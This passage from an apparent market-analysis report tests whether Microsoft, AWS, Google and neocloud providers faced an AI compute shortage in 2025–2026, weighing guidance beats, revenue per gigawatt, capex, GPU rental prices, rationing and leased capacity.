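Unexpected capacity gives the most direct test of a shortage because, unlike most new capacity, it does not follow from a forecast of demand. Microsoft's engineers sometimes free up machines mid-quarter or install new ones weeks early. If customers are waiting, Azure revenue should then beat Microsoft's forecast.

### Unexpected capacity at Microsoft

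Microsoft has described three cases of this kind. In October to December 2025, it sold the capacity that efficiency gains had freed for Azure. In January to March 2026, new capacity came online earlier in the quarter, and Microsoft said customers used more AI and non-AI services as a result. In April to June, efficiency gains and early deliveries gave Microsoft extra capacity, which it described as "quickly monetized".

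On the July 2026 call, Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked Hood whether Azure's growth was speeding up because Microsoft was coping better with the shortage. She said that the shortage continued and that this was why efficiency gains turned into revenue so quickly.

The table compares Microsoft's guidance for Azure with the results, in constant currency. The dollar amounts are estimates based on Azure's revenue a year earlier.

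| Quarter | Guidance | Result | Gap in points | Gap in dollars | What Microsoft said about capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | About 37% | 38% | 1 | $0.2 billion | Efficiency gains freed some for Azure |
| January–March 2026 | 37–38% | 39% | 1–2 | $0.2–0.4 billion | New capacity came early in the quarter |
| April–June 2026 | 39–40% | 43% | 3–4 | $0.6–0.9 billion | Efficiency gains and earlier delivery |
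| July–September 2026 | About 45% | 48% | 3 | $0.7 billion | Some outside capacity came late |

The last row is the easiest to calculate because Microsoft now publishes Azure's revenue, which Wheatley gives as $33.17 billion. Dividing by 1.48 puts the year-earlier figure at about $22.4 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth $0.22 billion and three points $0.67 billion. Microsoft rounds its percentages, so the true gap could be anywhere from about $0.45 billion to $0.9 billion.

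Microsoft gave the 45% forecast before it narrowed the definition of Azure in September. It also updated its quarterly forecast at that time, Nellis reported. Growth in April to June was only one point lower under the new definition, so the change probably explains little of the gap.

Over the four quarters, Azure's revenue was about $113 billion, roughly $2 billion (slightly under 2%) more than Microsoft had forecast. If most of the excess came from extra capacity, customers were ready to buy at least that much more at short notice, and they may have wanted far more.

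Comparing results with guidance also misses some of the effect, because Microsoft gives its guidance about four weeks into the quarter, when it already knows about some of the early capacity and can include it in the forecast. In April 2026, its Wisconsin data centre opened six weeks early, and Microsoft announced this on the same call as its forecast of 39–40% Azure growth. The early opening let Microsoft start earning revenue from the site sooner, but it can't explain why Azure later beat that forecast.

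### Growth in capacity and growth in revenue

Microsoft plans to double its data-centre footprint in two years, which implies growth of about 41% a year. Azure's revenue grew by 40% in the year to June 2026, from $72.6 billion to $101.9 billion, according to eWeek. We would expect the two rates to be this close if Microsoft sold all its new capacity as it arrived.

Revenue would also rise with capacity at a company that forecast its demand well and built accordingly. The match between Azure's growth and Microsoft's capacity is also less exact than it looks. Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt in October to December 2025 and about one more in each of the next two quarters. Eight quarters at that pace would add 8 gigawatts, which doubles the fleet only if Microsoft started with about 8. Capacity would then grow by 50% in the first year, from 8 to 12 gigawatts, and by 33% in the second, from 12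 to 16. Azure grew by 40% in one period and 48% in a later one. Both rates fall between 33% and 50%, but so would many others.

The same arithmetic gives a better test for 2027. If Microsoft keeps adding a gigawatt a quarter and capacity limits Azure's revenue, Azure's percentage growth should slow unless Microsoft raises prices, gives Azure a larger share of the capacity or gets more out of each machine.

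Microsoft's total also includes the machines that run Copilot and train its own models, so Azure's share could have grown faster or slower than the whole. Gigawatts also don't directly measure the computing that customers pay for, since newer chips do more work with the same power. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. No large cloud provider's revenue has grown nearly that fast, because the price of a given amount of computing falls as chips improve. Revenue per gigawatt should therefore be steadier than revenue per calculation, so gigawatts are the more useful measure here.

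AI revenue has outpaced AI capacity at Microsoft. The company planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in the year to June 2026. Microsoft said its AI business was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $37 billion in January to March, up 123% from a year earlier. If capacity had grown by exactly 80%, revenue per unit of capacity would have risen by about a quarter. Microsoft may have filled idle machines, made its machines more efficient, or sold more valuable services on them. The $37 billion includes revenue from Copilot subscriptions, which can grow without new GPUs if existing machines can serve the new users.

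Amazon is a counterexample, because its cloud revenue has grown more slowly than its power capacity. In October 2025 Jassy said AWS had twice as much power as in 2022. Its quarterly revenue had risen by about 61%, from $20.5 billion in July to September 2022 to $33.0 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue per gigawatt had therefore fallen by about a fifth.

Weak demand was part of the reason. Many companies cut their cloud bills in 2023, and AWS's revenue growth fell to 12% in the middle of that year. Timing also mattered, since AWS added 3.8 of those gigawatts in the final twelve months, and a site with power may still lack chips. AWS's revenue then grew by 39% in the year to July–September 2026. That acceleration is consistent with new capacity gradually relieving a shortage, but in the years before it, AWS doubled its power without coming close to doubling its sales.

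Google does not regularly publish how many gigawatts of capacity it adds, but it does publish its data centres' electricity use. This rose by 27% in 2024 to 30.8 terawatt-hours, an average draw of about 3.5 gigawatts. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 31% that year. Electricity use is only a rough measure of added cloud capacity, because Search, YouTube and Gemini use the same data centres and existing machines use more electricity when they work harder.

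### What outsiders can measure

Investors can check some of the companies' statements about capacity against independent estimates. Epoch AI uses satellite images to track construction at very large sites and counts the cooling equipment, which has to remove nearly all the heat the chips produce. It then compares the result with building and generator permits and company announcements. This method can show whether a site like Microsoft's in Wisconsin is opening roughly on schedule.

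Satellite imagery works best for a small number of giant campuses. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the sites covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Azure also runs in hundreds of smaller buildings and in space rented from other companies. Satellite images also can't show whether a working building is used to serve Azure's customers or to train Microsoft's own models.

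Chip shipments cover more of the market. Analysts can use the revenue of Nvidia and other chipmakers, along with typical prices, to estimate how many accelerators they have sold, then convert that number into computing power or electricity. But a chip that has left the factory may spend months in a warehouse, in transit or in a server that has no power yet. These estimates are good for checking whether a provider could have grown as fast as it says over a year or two, but they are much too coarse to explain a three-point surprise in one quarter.

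### Revenue per gigawatt

A provider's extra revenue divided by its extra gigawatts gives a rough idea of what new capacity earns. For extra revenue, the table uses the year-over-year rise in quarterly revenue, multiplied by four.

| Business and period | Rise in annualised revenue | Capacity added | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, year to September 2025 | $22 billion | 3.8 gigawatts that year | $5.8 billion |
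| AWS, year to September 2026 | $52 billion | 3.8 gigawatts the year before | $13.7 billion |
| Azure, year to September 2026 | $43 billion | About 4 gigawatts that year | About $11 billion |

The two AWS rows use the same gigawatts, but the first assumes that new capacity earns money immediately and the second assumes that it takes a year. Revenue per gigawatt more than doubles from the first row to the second. The true figure is probably in between, because AWS kept adding capacity in the second year. The Azure estimate assumes that Microsoft added one gigawatt in July to September 2026, as it had in each of the previous three quarters. Dividing the same revenue by only the 3 gigawatts added by June would give about $14 billion per gigawatt.

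A reasonable round estimate is that a gigawatt of mixed AI and ordinary capacity brings in about $10 billion of revenue a year. That is roughly a fifth of the $50 billion to $60 billion that Huang said a gigawatt of AI data centre costs to build. The estimate is too rough to judge whether a provider is short of capacity, but it can help check whether Microsoft's explanations account for about the right amount of revenue.

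If one gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, it earns about $1.7 billion in two months, roughly the time from Microsoft's April call to the end of June, or from its July call to the end of September. To beat its April–June guidance by $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion, Azure would have needed the equivalent of 0.35 to 0.5 extra gigawatts for all of May and June. If Microsoft's fleet was about 11 gigawatts by then, this is an efficiency gain of 3–5%. That seems easily achievable, since Microsoft also reported a 40% improvement that spring in how much work its most-used Copilot models could handle.

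Early delivery alone is very unlikely to explain the extra revenue. Microsoft added about one gigawatt in the quarter, so it would have had to bring every machine online three to five weeks sooner than it expected in late April. Hood's explanation in July, which put efficiency first and faster installation second, is consistent with these figures.

Faster installation still has a lasting effect. If Microsoft installs one gigawatt every 13 weeks, cutting the dock-to-live time by one week keeps nearly 0.08 more gigawatts in service at any time. At the same revenue per gigawatt, that capacity earns about $190 million a quarter, or nearly one percentage point of Azure's growth if Azure gets all of it. Dock-to-live time for new GPUs in the largest regions fell by nearly 20% in the first four months of 2026, so faster installation was a large source of extra revenue for Microsoft, whose customers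 were waiting for capacity.

Oracle's next results will provide another check. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to customers from June to August 2026, which would earn about $2.1 billion in a full quarter at $10 billion per gigawatt a year. If it delivered the capacity at an even pace, about half of that revenue was already in its June–August figure of $7.4 billion. The other half should appear from September to November, plus any revenue from new sites. A rise of much less than $1 billion would suggest that the $10 billion rate is too high for Oracle or that customers were slow to start using the machines.

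### Why capex is a poor guide to capacity

Most investors compare capex with cloud growth, because every provider publishes its capex each quarter. Microsoft's record shows how poorly capex tracks the capacity that customers can use.

| Quarter | Capex | Finance leases within capex | Cash paid for property and equipment | Capacity added | Azure growth, constant currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
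| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $29.9 billion | Nearly 1 gigawatt | 38% |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.9 billion | About 1 gigawatt | 39% |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.8 billion | About 1 gigawatt | 43% |

Capex fell by 15% between the first two quarters, yet Microsoft added at least as much capacity and Azure grew slightly faster. Cash spending rose while capex fell, partly because Microsoft records the full value of a long-term finance lease on a building as capex in the quarter the lease begins, and partly because it often pays for equipment some time after receiving it.

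Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 also fell by about a tenth between April and October, for reasons that have little to do with how much computing it wants. In April it expected to spend about $190 billion, including $25 billion for higher component prices. In July it cut the forecast to $175 billion because it assumed a longer life for its buildings, which moved future leases out of capex. In October it lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion, as Herrera reported.

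About three quarters of that cut came from lease accounting. The remaining $5 billion is close to how far July–September spending fell short of Microsoft's forecast. Microsoft had spent about $118 billion by the end of September, so the October total leaves around $52 billion for the last three months of the year. That is consistent with its forecast of more than $50 billion for the quarter and leaves little room to make up the missing $5 billion in 2026. This fits Microsoft's expectation that the late capacity will arrive in the first half of 2027.

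In July Microsoft also said that its payments on operating leases, which are not counted in capex, were rising. The more it relies on these leases, the more its capacity can grow without a matching rise in capex.

### The late capacity in July to September 2026

Azure's three-point beat that quarter looks like evidence against a shortage, because the late deliveries should have reduced Microsoft's revenue if it was short of machines.

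Azure beat its guidance even though some capacity arrived late, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Capex was $45.2 billion, about $5 billion below guidance. At the cost Huang gave, $5 billion buys about 0.1 gigawatts of capacity, which would earn about $250 million in a full quarter. That is just over one point of Azure's growth, or half a point if the machines had been due to arrive evenly through the quarter. Azure could have lost that revenue and still beaten its guidance comfortably through efficiency gains elsewhere. But if some of the late capacity was under operating leases, the capex gap understates the delay.

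October to December 2026 is a harder test because the late machines would have earned a full quarter's rent by then. Microsoft still expects Azure to grow by 49–50%. If Azure beats that forecast by a wide margin while the machines are still missing, and Microsoft cannot show large efficiency gains, it will become more likely that Azure had some spare capacity.

### Cautious guidance

Companies, including Microsoft, often set guidance they expect to beat. Azure grew 35% in constant currency in January to March 2025 and 39% in April to June, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Hood had forecast 31–32% and 34–35%. Azure beat its guidance again in July to September 2025, so it had already done so for three quarters in a row before the four quarters in the earlier table. A gap of three points is about normal for Azure and does not on its own show that unexpected capacity arrived.

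Hood's explanations for these gaps are more informative. In April 2025 she said that most of the outperformance had come from Azure's ordinary, non-AI services, and that the only real upside in AI had come from early delivery to some customers. Microsoft was then reporting a shortage of AI capacity but not of ordinary servers, so unexpectedly strong demand could raise revenue from its ordinary services, while its AI revenue could rise further only if more capacity arrived. By October 2025 Microsoft was reporting shortages across all workloads, and from then up to June 2026 it attributed each gap in growth to extra capacity.

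A spreading shortage would produce that change. But Microsoft wrote each explanation after seeing the results, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra revenue came from added supply and how much from higher demand.

Hood's guidance does not always leave enough room for a comfortable beat. In October to December 2024, Azure grew by 31%, at the bottom of its guidance of 31–32%, because problems with Microsoft's own sales efforts weakened sales of non-AI services. Those weak sales held Azure back even though AI capacity was also short.

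### GitHub Copilot's new pricing

In June 2026 GitHub Copilot began charging customers by usage. Microsoft said that consumption after the change was higher than it had expected, and that this helped Azure's growth in April to June. GitHub Copilot's revenue rose by more than 60% from the previous quarter. A pricing change can raise revenue even if the machines do the same work, so part of that quarter's gap did not come from new capacity.

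Pricing probably accounts for a small part of the gap, because leaving out GitHub and a few smaller products lowers that quarter's growth by only one point. If Microsoft expected GitHub to grow about as fast as the rest of Azure, pricing accounts for about one point of the gap and the rest of Azure for two or three.

None of GitHub's revenue counted towards the 48% in July to September, even though use of paid credits for its AI agents more than doubled, according to CRN.

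### Contracts that start paying on delivery

Many of Microsoft's GPUs have a buyer before they arrive. When a data centre opens for a customer who signed up two years earlier, revenue starts at once, even if no one else is waiting, and it may do so even if the customer no longer needs all the capacity. According to Herrera, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, however much it uses.

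According to Constantin, the investment bank Stifel estimated that about half of Azure's growth in the year to June 2026 came from OpenAI. If a few large contracts produce most of the growth, revenue will closely follow the schedule for delivering capacity, and a chart of revenue and capacity will look like a shortage that affects all customers, whether or not there is one.

A late delivery under such a contract still reduces the provider's revenue that quarter, so capacity does affect revenue. But the objection weakens the conclusion that many other customers are waiting.

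Capacity that Microsoft frees through efficiency gains is better evidence on this point, because Microsoft had probably not promised it to anyone. Microsoft still sold this capacity within the quarter, and in April to June 2026 it included CPUs, which customers use for far more than AI. Microsoft has not said who bought it, and OpenAI could have taken much of it, since large customers can often use more than they have reserved.

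On the October 2026 call, Nadella contrasted Microsoft's broad customer base with having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", CRN reported. He said the latter could produce a few good quarters but was "not a business". Microsoft would take large deals if the price was right, he added, and would otherwise be patient. If Microsoft can turn down large orders and still grow by 48%, it probably has other customers for its machines. But he did not say how many such orders Microsoft had refused, and Azure's growth seems to have relied heavily on OpenAI.

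Accounting can also move revenue between quarters. In its January 2026 guidance, Microsoft warned that Azure's growth depends partly on how much revenue it recognises immediately under certain contracts. A quarter with more of those contracts would show faster growth even without extra capacity or use.

### Google's sales of TPU systems

Google Cloud's growth of 103% in July to September 2026 is the weakest evidence about rented capacity, because it includes sales of TPU systems for customers' own data centres.

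The size of the increase suggests these systems mattered. Google Cloud's revenue rose from $24.8 billion in April to June to $30.7 billion in the next quarter. If each gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, Google would have needed about 2.4 gigawatts of new capacity, fully rented for the whole quarter, to earn the extra $5.9 billion. That is more than twice what Microsoft has been adding each quarter. Google also sells access to its Gemini models, which may earn much more per gigawatt than rented machines, so some of the increase could have come from better use of existing capacity.

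Google has not said how much revenue the TPU systems brought in. A year earlier, Google Cloud's quarterly revenue was about $15.1 billion. If TPU systems contributed $3 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, growth without them was about 83%, and if they contributed $6 billion, it was about 64%. Either rate would be faster than Azure's, so Google Cloud's rented and software services were probably growing quickly too.

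TPU sales may also reduce Google's later cloud revenue. Each system Google sells is one that its waiting cloud customers cannot use, unless Google has more chips than its powered buildings can hold. In that case, selling the surplus does not reduce its rental revenue. Google Cloud's revenue could also fall if deliveries of TPU systems drop in a later quarter, even while the capacity it rents out is growing.

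## What prices and rented capacity show

When demand exceeds supply, either prices rise or sellers ration what they have. Research firms and trading platforms publish hourly rental prices for accelerators, so readers can use them to check executives' claims without relying entirely on the hyperscalers.

### Measuring the price of a GPU-hour

Sellers charge very different amounts for the same chip. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists hourly rates for Nvidia's H100 from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at a hyperscaler. The level of a price index therefore depends heavily on which sellers and contracts it covers.

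The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two series. One is an hourly average across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily, according to the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The other covers one-year H100 contracts and is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants, checked against actual deals, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*.

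Two other firms supply the indices behind planned futures contracts. Silicon Data's index measures what neoclouds charge for on-demand rentals, which have no fixed term, and excludes hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Ornn's index tracks live spot trades, according to Markets Media's *ICE, Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures* (2026). Spot prices react fastest, but they mostly cover leftover capacity, and most rentals by value are under contracts of six months or longer.

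### The fall from 2023 to 2025

The table shows SemiAnalysis' two price series for the H100, in dollars per GPU-hour. The contract column gives the range of the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
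| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, puts H100 rents at about $8 an hour at their peak. Crosley also gives Silicon Data's figures, which fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

Rental prices can fall like this even when demand is strong. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. Customers who can use either will pay at most $2 an hour for the old one. If it used to rent for $4, its price halves, even if customers have rented every chip of both kinds and want more.

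Still, the fall in prices is evidence against a general shortage of accelerators in 2025. One-year H100 contracts were getting cheaper while Microsoft and Amazon were telling investors that they were short of capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds had far more GPUs in stock before late 2025 and competed hard on price to keep them in use, so a customer who needed only H100s could get them.

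The most likely explanation is that the hyperscalers were short of powered buildings with chips already in them, which the neoclouds had. A bank that keeps its data on Azure may wait for Azure capacity rather than move to a cheaper neocloud. So 2025 prices are consistent with Microsoft missing out on revenue, but they don't support the broader claim that the world was out of AI compute.

### The rise in 2026

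Contract prices began to rise at the end of 2025. The midpoint for one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March 2026. The composite index hardly moved in those months, even though SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Many sellers had evidently run out of machines without raising their posted prices.

Spot prices for newer chips rose much faster. Tunguz (2026) reported that the rent for a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index. The price of the older H100 followed, rising 63% in a month on Ornn's data, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

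The H100's price gains are better evidence of scarcity than the B200's, because the H100 went on sale in 2022 and did not improve in 2026, while its competitors did. In the example above, the old chip's price can rise from $2 to $2.80 only if the new one's rises to $8.40 or customers cannot get the new one at all. Ornn's H100 rental price rose by 22% in the month to 7 September 2026, to $3.28. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes this rise to companies being unable to get enough of the newer chips.

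Higher costs explain part of the rise in rental prices. Early in 2026, server makers raised the price of AI servers by more than the extra cost of memory. SemiAnalysis found that some operators delayed or dropped their plans as a result. But rising costs alone would have left some machines available at the higher price, and by March SemiAnalysis found almost none available to rent, whatever the contract length.

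The H100's rental price has also varied too much for any single month to prove much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October a neocloud index of completed rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the H100 was at $2.95 by late November. That is above the lows of 2025 but less than half the composite index's level in late 2023.

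Rental prices have risen more for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It rented for $4.56 in early September and $6.88 in late November, though the two figures may come from different indices.

### Signs of a cooler market in November 2026

In late November, however, several reports suggested that GPU rental prices were falling. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs it had built up for its own AI work, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers pay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also reports that prices on Ornn's index had fallen from recent peaks by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200. SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown".

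SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the going rate. That price is still about 10% above what an H200 cost on Ornn's index in early September.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed. The brokers' reports are worth taking seriously because customers who had reserved too much in a shortage would be among the first to sell when it eased.

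One cause was a new US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which freed some of those chips for other customers. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the rule had caused a one-off dip in on-demand prices, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, guessed that about a gigawatt might return to the market, which is as much as Microsoft alone adds in a quarter.

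By early December, renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index, 40% more than three months before. SemiAnalysis put the price at $6.62, up 20%. The gap probably reflects the weight SemiAnalysis gives to hyperscalers, whose prices change less often.

*Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is selling such clusters, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, the shortage is easing first for customers with modest needs, and spot price indices will reflect that before the contracts that produce most cloud revenue do.

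GPU rents also cannot rise forever unless the people who use AI spend enough to support them. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) points out that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, and that businesses' spending on AI grew more slowly. An AI lab can pay more per GPU while earning less per token only if each GPU produces many more tokens or investors cover the difference.

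### What the hyperscalers charge

In June 2025 Amazon cut AWS's price for H100s by about 44%, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The cut suggests that AWS had enough H100s to meet demand at the old price, since a company with a long queue for them would have had little reason to charge less. AWS may still have been short of power and newer chips at the time, as Jassy said.

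Amazon changed direction in January 2026, when it raised the price of Capacity Blocks, GPU reservations that customers pay for in advance, by about 15% for its H200 machines. IntuitionLabs found that by October 2026 one H100 in a Capacity Block cost $5.97 an hour. It had put AWS's H100 price at $3 to $4 in late 2025. If the two figures refer to comparable products, the price rose by roughly 50% to 100%.

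AWS charged the same $5.97 in every region it listed, from crowded Northern Virginia to Oregon. With a single price, customers have no price incentive to choose regions with spare machines, so AWS has to limit what it sells in the full ones.

Google's list price for an H100 was about $11.06 an hour in July 2026, but large customers rarely pay list prices. They negotiate private discounts, so a provider can raise its real prices considerably by giving smaller discounts, without changing its list prices.

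The discount on AWS's spot machines is one of the few cloud discounts the public can see. AWS normally sells this spare capacity for less because it can take the machines back at short notice. SemiAnalysis reported that in spring 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200 in these machines, which is close to the full on-demand price, so the discount had almost disappeared.

### Why providers ration

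Hyperscalers have other ways to limit sales. A new customer of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud usually starts with a very small GPU quota, often zero, and must ask for more. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in some US regions, including Northern Virginia and Texas, and that the restrictions affected ordinary servers as well as GPUs. None of the large providers discloses how many customers are on its waiting lists or how often it refuses quota increases.

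Neoclouds also ration capacity. Some of the largest stopped renting out single servers in early 2026. Others asked for larger advance payments and longer contracts, which raise the customer's cost without changing the hourly price.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 GPUs, and customers would rent exactly that many at $4.00 an hour. If it charges $3.40 instead, or 15% less, it gives up 60 cents an hour on each GPU and has to ration them. If customers want to spend the same total at either price, they will want about 117,600 GPUs at $3.40, and demand for about 17,600 will go unmet.

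| | Charge $3.40 | Raise the price to $4.00 | Keep $3.40 and add 17,600 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs wanted | 117,600 | 100,000 | 117,600 |
| GPUs rented | 100,000 | 100,000 | 117,600 |
| Revenue per quarter | $745 million | $876 million | $876 million |

The provider's forgone revenue is about $131 million a quarter, and the price rise alone would bring in the same amount.

The length of the queue depends on how sensitive customers are to price. If each 1% cut in price raised demand by only about 0.5%, the same 15% underpricing would leave about 8,500 requests unmet. If each 1% cut raised demand by about 2%, it would leave about 38,400 unmet. A small pricing error can therefore create a long waiting list when customers are very sensitive to price.

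Existing contracts are the main reason a provider does not charge $4.00. If 80% of its GPUs are under contract at $3.40, the higher price applies only to the other 20%, and the provider gains about $26 million a quarter instead of $131 million. That gain may not be worth angering customers.

A provider may also choose to keep a promising start-up waiting for three months rather than drive it away with a sudden price rise. Competition limits price rises too, though less when rivals have no spare capacity either.

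A steep price rise during a shortage would be awkward for AWS or Microsoft to explain to regulators, who may be watching their prices. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for the two companies, and in November the European Commission opened its own inquiries into both.

Rationing can make a shortage worse. Customers with on-demand machines fear that they won't get them back if they release them, so they keep paying for them through weeks when they have little use for them. SemiAnalysis saw this in early 2026 and also heard of customers who sublet parts of their clusters. An idle machine still counts as sold in the provider's accounts if a customer is paying for it, although a higher price might have freed it for someone else.

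### Capacity that hyperscalers rent from others

Paying a competitor for machines is stronger evidence of a shortage than talking about one. Microsoft has done this on a large scale. In September 2025, Nebius announced a contract under which Microsoft would pay $17.4 billion through 2031, with an option to raise this to $19.4 billion. In November, IREN announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, with 20% paid in advance. Bloomberg put Microsoft's total commitments to neoclouds at about $60 billion that month.

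The IREN contract is the easiest to compare with what capacity earns. Microsoft is renting about 200 megawatts of computing equipment for roughly $1.9 billion a year, or $9.7 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of mixed cloud capacity seems to bring in only slightly more, about $10 billion a year. Microsoft can probably earn more than that average from new AI chips, but it would still make much less profit at this price than it would expect from its own machines. It is unlikely to have agreed to the price if it had expected to have enough suitable machines.

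The contract is evidence of what Microsoft expected to need from 2026 onwards, not of how many customers were waiting when it signed. Renting for five years is also less risky than constructing a building that lasts for decades, so a cautious company might rent some capacity even if it had the power and land to build.

In some deals, the hyperscaler's main contribution is its credit rating. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler signs the lease with a neocloud and resells the computing to an AI lab. The hyperscaler's excellent credit rating lets the neocloud borrow more cheaply, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. Such a lease shows that the lab wanted computing but is little evidence of whether the hyperscaler's other customers were waiting for it.

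Pichai said in October 2026 that Google had leased short-term capacity over the previous year to help some of its customers, EconoTimes reported. He added that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much computing. He gave no prices, amounts or names.

In one public lease, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month until June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). That is about $2.8 billion a quarter, or 9% of Google Cloud's revenue from July to September 2026. Google designs its own accelerators and was selling some of them to outsiders at the time, so paying a rival this much suggests that Google was short of finished, powered capacity more than of chips.

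Parekh writes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts on 90 days' notice. If that applies to Google's contract, Google has firmly committed to only about $2.8 billion of the roughly $28 billion it would pay by June 2029. It is also not public how much of the capacity goes to Cloud's customers and how much to Google's own products and research.

### What neoclouds say about sold-out machines

Neoclouds have the same motive as hyperscalers to say demand is strong, and they often carry more debt. Their contract renewals are better evidence of demand than their general statements, because a customer whose contract is ending can leave. In November 2025, CoreWeave said a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original.

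New one-year H100 contracts were then near their lowest price ever. The customer may have wanted to keep one large cluster together or avoid the work of moving, so the renewal shows what those machines were worth to that customer, not the general market price of an H100. By early 2026 such renewals were no longer unusual. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were renewing H100s at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, in some cases for another four years.

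Nebius also said in November 2025 that its available capacity had limited the size of a contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. The following autumn it raised its GPU rental prices by up to 21%, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| On-demand product | Before 1 October 2026 | From 1 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 an hour | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
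| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |
| CPU, per virtual processor | $0.012 | $0.015 | 25% |
| Memory, per gigabyte | $0.0032 | $0.0045 | 41% |

The price increases for CPUs and memory are consistent with the shortages of both. Nebius's costs explain its higher H100 prices less convincingly, because it bought most of those machines, including their memory, before memory became expensive. It could charge more because customers had few alternatives.

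Buyers had similar trouble. When SemiAnalysis looked for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero". SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange deals in it, so some exaggeration is likely, but two months later it also warned of lower prices.

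### Profit margins

A provider that can charge more because its product is scarce should earn a higher profit margin. Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9% a year later.

If higher prices alone had caused the rise in margins, Google Cloud would have had to raise its average price by about 22% in a year. That is very unlikely, because much of its revenue comes from office software and from contracts at prices agreed earlier. Faster growth also spreads the cost of engineers and sales staff over more revenue. Google also uses its own chips and models, and S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) notes that this lets a provider keep profit that would otherwise go to outside suppliers. Both factors would raise margins even without a shortage.

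Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, which excludes research and sales costs, fell instead, from 69% in January to March 2025 to 67% in October to December. This does not show that Microsoft had spare capacity, because a shortage can also lower its margin, especially if Microsoft makes customers wait instead of charging them more. Microsoft pays neoclouds for machines that it could run more cheaply itself if it had the buildings. The margin also covers Microsoft 365, where heavier use of Copilot adds costs but little revenue, and AI services in general cost more to run than older software.

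## What order backlogs show

Executives often cite backlog as proof that customers want more than providers can deliver. In April 2026, Anat Ashkenazi pointed to Google Cloud's record backlog when she told investors that capex would rise significantly again in 2027. JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked on the same call whether Google's spending could keep up with the backlog, according to Alphabet's transcript. Ashkenazi said Google was raising capex to meet demand but did not say by how much.

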